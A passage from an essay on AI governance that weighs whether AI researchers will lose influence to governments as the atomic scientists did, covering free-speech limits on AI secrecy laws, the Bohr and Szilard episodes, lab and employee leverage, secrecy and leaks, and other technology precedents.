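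The law would then have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts presume that orders not to publish, known as prior restraints, are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher conclude that the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Their doubts about classification are more convincing because they favour restricting dangerous AI.

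Most AI papers would probably fail that test. A paper describing a cheaper training method does no harm until somebody spends months and a great deal of money using it, and even then the resulting model may be harmless. The nearest nuclear precedent helps the government only slightly. In 1979 a federal judge, relying partly on the Atomic Energy Act, stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the judge's decision. To defend an AI secrecy law, the government would have to point to dangers much vaguer than those of publishing a bomb design.

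Controls on models would be easier to defend in court than controls on papers. In the 1990s, courts in California treated the source code of an encryption program as protected speech because people read it, but the appeals court did not extend this to code that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They expect courts to allow a licensing system if it has clear standards and fair procedures. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the status of weights unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Controls on open-weight models are harder to defend because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent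 Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate them.

Even if a US secrecy law were constitutional, researchers in China or Europe could still make the same discoveries and publish them. American researchers who wanted to warn the public could go to prison under the law for explaining exactly what they feared.

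## Does the atomic scientists' history predict that of AI researchers?

A secrecy law would put AI researchers in roughly the position the physicists held in 1943. Some writers expect them to end up with as little influence as the physicists had, whatever Congress does. The argument from precedent has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The atomic scientists had expertise, prestige, access to leaders and good arguments.
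2. They still failed on the decisions they cared about most.
3. They failed because other people held the power to decide, and those people could do without them once the bomb existed.
4. AI researchers are in the same position.
5. So governments will set AI researchers aside too, once they treat AI as strategically important.

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis make the fullest case for the nuclear half of this argument in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a study for the consultancy Bismarck Analysis. They conclude that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker" (quoted in Langosco, 2022, *Linkpost*), and add that understanding how governments work improves a scientist's chances of influencing decisions but doesn't guarantee it.

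Their account of Niels Bohr shows why they think so. In 1944 Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to try to avoid an arms race. Churchill rejected the idea outright in May. In August Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed about approaching the Soviets and expected Churchill to change his mind. A month later he and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and secretly agreed to keep the project hidden, continue developing atomic weapons after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance. Bohr was one of the most famous scientists alive and had apparently persuaded Roosevelt in person, but the two leaders still rejected his proposal.

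Langosco is not fully convinced that only decision-makers can reliably have influence, but accepts the weaker claim that anyone who wants influence needs a good understanding of the institutions involved.

### Did the atomic scientists fail?

The first premise is true of the atomic scientists as a whole but not of each camp. FAS's *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* says that Robert Gilpin, in a 1962 book, sorted them into three schools: control, finite containment and infinite containment. Only the control school descended from the Franck Report. In June 1945 the scientists with the best access, the four members of the Scientific Panel, recommended using the bomb, while those who argued against it had to leave their report with an assistant. Bohr was unusual in having both the access and the argument. AI researchers are better placed in this respect, because several lab heads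 share their staff's worries and can get a meeting at the White House.

Whether the second premise holds depends on which decisions one counts. From 1939 until late 1944, Szilard's main fear was that Germany would be the only country with a bomb, which did not happen. The scientists won civilian control of atomic energy in 1946 and later helped to limit missile defences. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits them with foresight and some notable successes, but thinks it is not obvious that their efforts did good overall.

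The atomic scientists failed to get international control, but so did people with far more power. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, drafted plans for it in 1944 and 1945. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, urged an agreement with the Soviet Union in September 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, meaning there were more than enough causes to produce it. This is a problem for Burja and Lerangis, because a scientist who had become Secretary of War would still have needed Stalin's consent. The scientists' lack of office therefore cannot be the main reason they lost on the issue that mattered most to many of them. A reader who replied to Langosco similarly argued that Bohr and Szilard were hardly powerless and failed because the task was so hard.

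Some people would not call it a failure when officials overrule scientists. The New Atlantis argues that researchers captivated by discovery cannot be relied on for sound policy judgement, which ultimately rests with "statesmen and citizens". That is a good reason to deny scientists a veto. But citizens could not judge whether to use the bomb in July 1945, because the government had not told them it existed. The principle supports AI researchers who publish their fears and ask elected governments to act on them.

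### Were they powerless because they were dispensable?

The order of events in the third premise is wrong. According to Ord, when Bush brought Roosevelt the British findings in 1941, he mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt decided against this for the United States and assigned policy to a small group of senior officials, including Bush. Bush then told the scientists not to discuss policy at all. Ord considers this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about atomic policy came from scientists, and officials could have commissioned their advice without promising to follow it.

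The government could not do without the scientists during the war. Research made up only about 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, but Ord thinks that no country could have found many more elite physicists, whatever it paid. The physicists therefore had the least say when the government needed them most. They could have threatened to stop, but hardly any of them wanted to while Germany might be ahead. Being dispensable explains their defeat over the hydrogen bomb in 1950 much better than their defeat in 1945. The lesson for AI researchers is that being needed gives them influence only if they are willing to withhold their work.

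Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* explains this differently, by comparing Szilard with Bush. Bush left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Washington before the war and learned how the city worked. In 1940 he won over the military, Congress and Roosevelt's closest aide, then got the President's approval for a new weapons research agency in less than ten minutes. He later admitted that his critics were right to call this an end run around established channels. Once in charge, he let nobody else do the same. When the physicist Ernest Lawrence pressed him to speed up fission research, Bush told him to use the agency's procedures or act as a complete outsider.

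Szilard could collect signatures, but he had no organisation behind him and little political skill. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that experts' influence depends on political sophistication, which many atomic scientists lacked. The diplomat George Kennan met some of them in 1946 and described them as politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

Better tactics would probably have helped Szilard, but Bush's success does not show that they would have got him what he wanted. Bush asked for money and authority to develop weapons during a war, and he mostly left their use to generals and politicians. The government had good reason to agree to that, whereas Szilard was asking it to give something up.

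### How the AI researchers' position differs

Palladium raises the question of whether Szilard would have kept control of nuclear technology if he had built his own organisation to make the bomb. AI is close to a test of this, because people who feared the technology founded some of the companies that now build it, and those companies, rather than the state, own the models. Their chief executives resemble Vannevar Bush more than Szilard because they have large organisations, money and lobbyists.

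Ownership has given them some influence but no veto. This year the US government used both its purchasing power and its export controls against Anthropic. The company kept its models out of autonomous weapons, but it could not keep Fable 5 on the market when the Commerce Department objected. Ownership gives power to companies, not to the researchers they employ, so a worried engineer whose chief executive disagrees is in much the same position as a Met Lab chemist under Arthur Compton.

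Such an engineer does have more bargaining power than the chemist had. A lab must keep improving its models to stay in business, so it still needs its staff after each release, and they can easily move to a rival. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days.

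Neither case shows that staff can restrain a company for long. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025, and OpenAI's employees used their power to keep their boss, not to slow the company down. Employees may also lose this power. A lab that automated AI research would need few of its researchers, perhaps fewer than the hundred or so people Edward Teller thought enough for a hydrogen bomb. If AI researchers want to bargain, they should probably do it before their work is automated.

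AI researchers can also speak publicly, which the physicists could not do until after Hiroshima. This is a large advantage, but public attention does not reliably lead to support for restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe cite surveys from September 1945 in which about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought that other countries would soon make one anyway.

Other differences make the AI researchers' task harder. A lab that slows down can lose customers and investors to its rivals, whereas no physicist's employer lost sales when he kept a result secret. AI is also already useful throughout the economy, so governments have more to lose by slowing it than they did with atomic energy in the 1940s, when nobody knew its commercial value.

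Zaidi and Dafoe point out that anyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, while the danger of AI accidents is subtle and depends on theory. It is also harder for other countries to see what a lab is training than to detect a nuclear test. Governments may also have less reason to stop improving AI than to stop building bombs. Once a country is sure it could retaliate after an attack, more bombs add little to its security, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

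The fourth premise is therefore currently false. The heads of labs have more power than any atomic scientist had, and their staff have somewhat more for now, but they want something that governments will find harder to grant. The premise would become much more accurate if a government took over the labs or classified their research, because researchers would then lose both their freedom to speak publicly and their choice of employer.

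### How much time secrecy buys

Writers who study the same history for practical lessons often pay less attention to who had power. Ord, for example, looks at how long secrets lasted. Despite the Manhattan Project's security, important ideas reached the Soviet Union about two months to two years after each breakthrough. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme noted that his latest batch of stolen documents was about 3,000 pages long.

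Even an attempt to remove a secret could reveal it. The first printing of the Smyth Report included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which waste products can absorb enough neutrons to shut a reactor down. The government deleted the sentence from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

Ord argues that labs must research control alongside capability, rather than build powerful AI first and make it safe just before it becomes dangerous. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he argues, rivals would soon have the main ideas, leaving the leader almost no time to work on safety. Ord concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including many Western sympathisers who spied without pay. But open-weight models have recently followed closed ones within months, apparently without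 spying on that scale, so his conclusion does not depend on espionage.

His range applies to ideas, and the Soviet Union still took until 1949 to test a bomb because it had to build reactors and plants first. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished product and would need only computers to run it, so the leader could lose its advantage much faster after a leak from an AI lab.

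Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In 1942 Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A few colleagues calculated that it could not, and they were right, but nobody outside the project could check their work. In 1954 weapons scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted. An AI lab that assesses its own unreleased model may also miss mistakes that outsiders might catch, which is one reason to let them test it.

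### Brief openings for radical proposals

Zaidi and Dafoe find it surprising how much the scientists achieved in the 1940s. In ordinary times officials would have dismissed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan as naive, but within months a modified version was American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was possible because the technology was spectacularly disruptive and there was a widespread feeling that normal international politics had failed.

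Much of the support for international control was shallow. Some officials backed it because it was popular, or because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned many Americans against it, and by the middle of that year, less than a year after the opportunity arose, the administration had largely given up hope.

Individual officials changed their minds too. In December 1944 Stimson wanted political concessions from Moscow before sharing anything. By September 1945, days before he retired, he was arguing for an agreement without those concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he may have wanted a legacy and had little left to risk, and they advise reformers to look for officials who are about to leave. António Guterres, who called for a global AI framework in his last weeks at the United Nations, fits this description, but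 departing officials cannot see a proposal through.

General Groves benefited most from secrecy in these debates. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, and few people could challenge him because he controlled the evidence. Bush and others correctly thought it would take far less time. Secrecy confused even the military. A plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, counting reserves, to attack 17 Soviet cities, but the United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year.

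These findings suggest that AI researchers should have detailed proposals ready before the next crisis and should resist attempts to keep the evidence secret. The Trump administration's unpublished testing framework is a current example of such secrecy. Preparation has limits, though. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer and better informed policymaking would have produced international control in 1946.

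### Lasting institutions

After the war Szilard finally built organisations, as Bush had done earlier. Palladium credits him with helping to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Pugwash conferences and the Council for a Livable World, a lobbying group. All of them still exist in some form. Palladium presents this as his more successful period, although the top decision-makers still excluded him.

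Unlike a petition, an organisation can keep experts, contacts and worked-out proposals together through the years when nobody in power is interested, until an opening comes. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message* describes seven decades in which the federation repeatedly reinvented itself as the issues and its funding changed. In August 2015, according to the federation, 29 scientists wrote to President Obama in support of the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, continuing a tradition that began in 1945.

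An organisation can survive without having much influence. Obama already wanted the Iran agreement, and the United States abandoned it in 2018. People also remember the organisations that lasted and forget the ones that folded. Still, there is more evidence for relying on lasting organisations than for relying on one famous letter. The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how scientists and strategists developed the theory of arms control in the late 1950s, years before governments negotiated treaties based on it. He counted Szilard among the most important influences on their thinking, though Szilard held no office.

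### Can a warning start the race it fears?

Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing." He regretted a letter that was meant to prevent a catastrophe but helped start the American programme. The worry for AI is similar, because a researcher who tells a government that a technology could be overwhelmingly powerful gives it a reason to build the technology first as well as a reason to be careful.

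A secret memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in early 1940 is better evidence than Einstein's letter, which had little effect at first. They warned the British government that no shelter would protect people from a German atomic bomb, and concluded that the best defence was the threat of a similar bomb. They therefore urged Britain to start work at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. The memorandum contributed to the British, American and Soviet programmes. It led to the British study that persuaded Roosevelt to authorise a full effort in 1941, and a Soviet spy, John Cairncross, sent Moscow a summary of that study in September 1941.

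Germany, the rival the Allies feared, was hardly racing. Its army gave up on a quick bomb in 1942, but the Allies did surprisingly little spying on the German project until after they had landed in France. Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to build more of their own. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful.

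Frisch and Peierls could reply that they had no way of knowing this. Frisch later said the idea was fairly obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too. Ord agrees that racing Germany was reasonable, since Germany had an early start and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. But he thinks signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, so the race did some harm even though it was justified. *reflections on making the atomic bomb* adds that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and probably in several countries at about the same time, though nobody can say whether that would have been safer.

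Warnings seem less likely to start a race in AI, because companies were racing before most of them appeared. A warning could still draw governments further in, and the request it contains makes a difference. Einstein, Frisch and Peierls asked their governments to work on the dangerous technology themselves, while *Pacing the Frontier* asks for a coordinated way to slow it down. Officials can ignore the request and act only on what they learn about the technology's power, as Washington largely did with Bohr. Researchers can reduce that risk by also reporting how far ahead the supposed rival really is, which the physicists failed to find out until late in the war.

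### What one case can establish

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found the analogy useful in three ways that do not require the technologies to be very similar. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry precisely. It shows what to avoid. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed them to presidents.

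The failed Baruch Plan of 1946 is a good example of the second use. Hatz cites a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China would probably see an AI agreement that froze the American labs' lead the same way. This lesson holds even though model weights are very different from uranium, because it concerns how a rival reacts to an unequal offer.

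None of these uses of the history is a forecast. The 43 studies draw heavily on the same history, and Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI, so they don't count as 43 separate tests of the pessimistic argument. She also notes that as AI has developed, researchers have shifted from studying the 1940s to studying later treaties and inspection agencies, so the most relevant comparison may change faster than anyone can study it. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the period they studied is in some ways a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They recommend learning from how people behaved at each step instead of relying on the final outcome.

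One failure should change a forecast only a little. In an example with invented figures, governments disregard worried insiders 90% of the time under one theory and half the time under another. Someone who considers the theories equally likely would give the next group a 70% chance of failing. Learning of one failure raises this to 76%, and then learning of one success lowers it to 61%. The success changes the forecast more because it is strong evidence against the first theory.

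Nuclear physics is one of many possible precedents for AI. RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, and cryptographers and software companies fought the controls until the government relaxed most of them in 2000. Biologists got their temporary moratorium in 1974. The same year, chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons after the biologist Matthew Meselson and others had argued for it.

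In the encryption case, as in AI, private companies owned much of the technology, but both the experts and their employers wanted fewer restrictions. AI researchers who want a slowdown are asking for something that costs their employers money. The reader who answered Langosco thought that successful scientists had been no more influential than Bohr and Szilard, but that their conclusions had better suited governments' interests.

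*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones, and outside the military, manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute. This pattern is a better reason for pessimism than Szilard's story because it covers many technologies. However, it concerns what governments will give up, not whether they listen to scientists.
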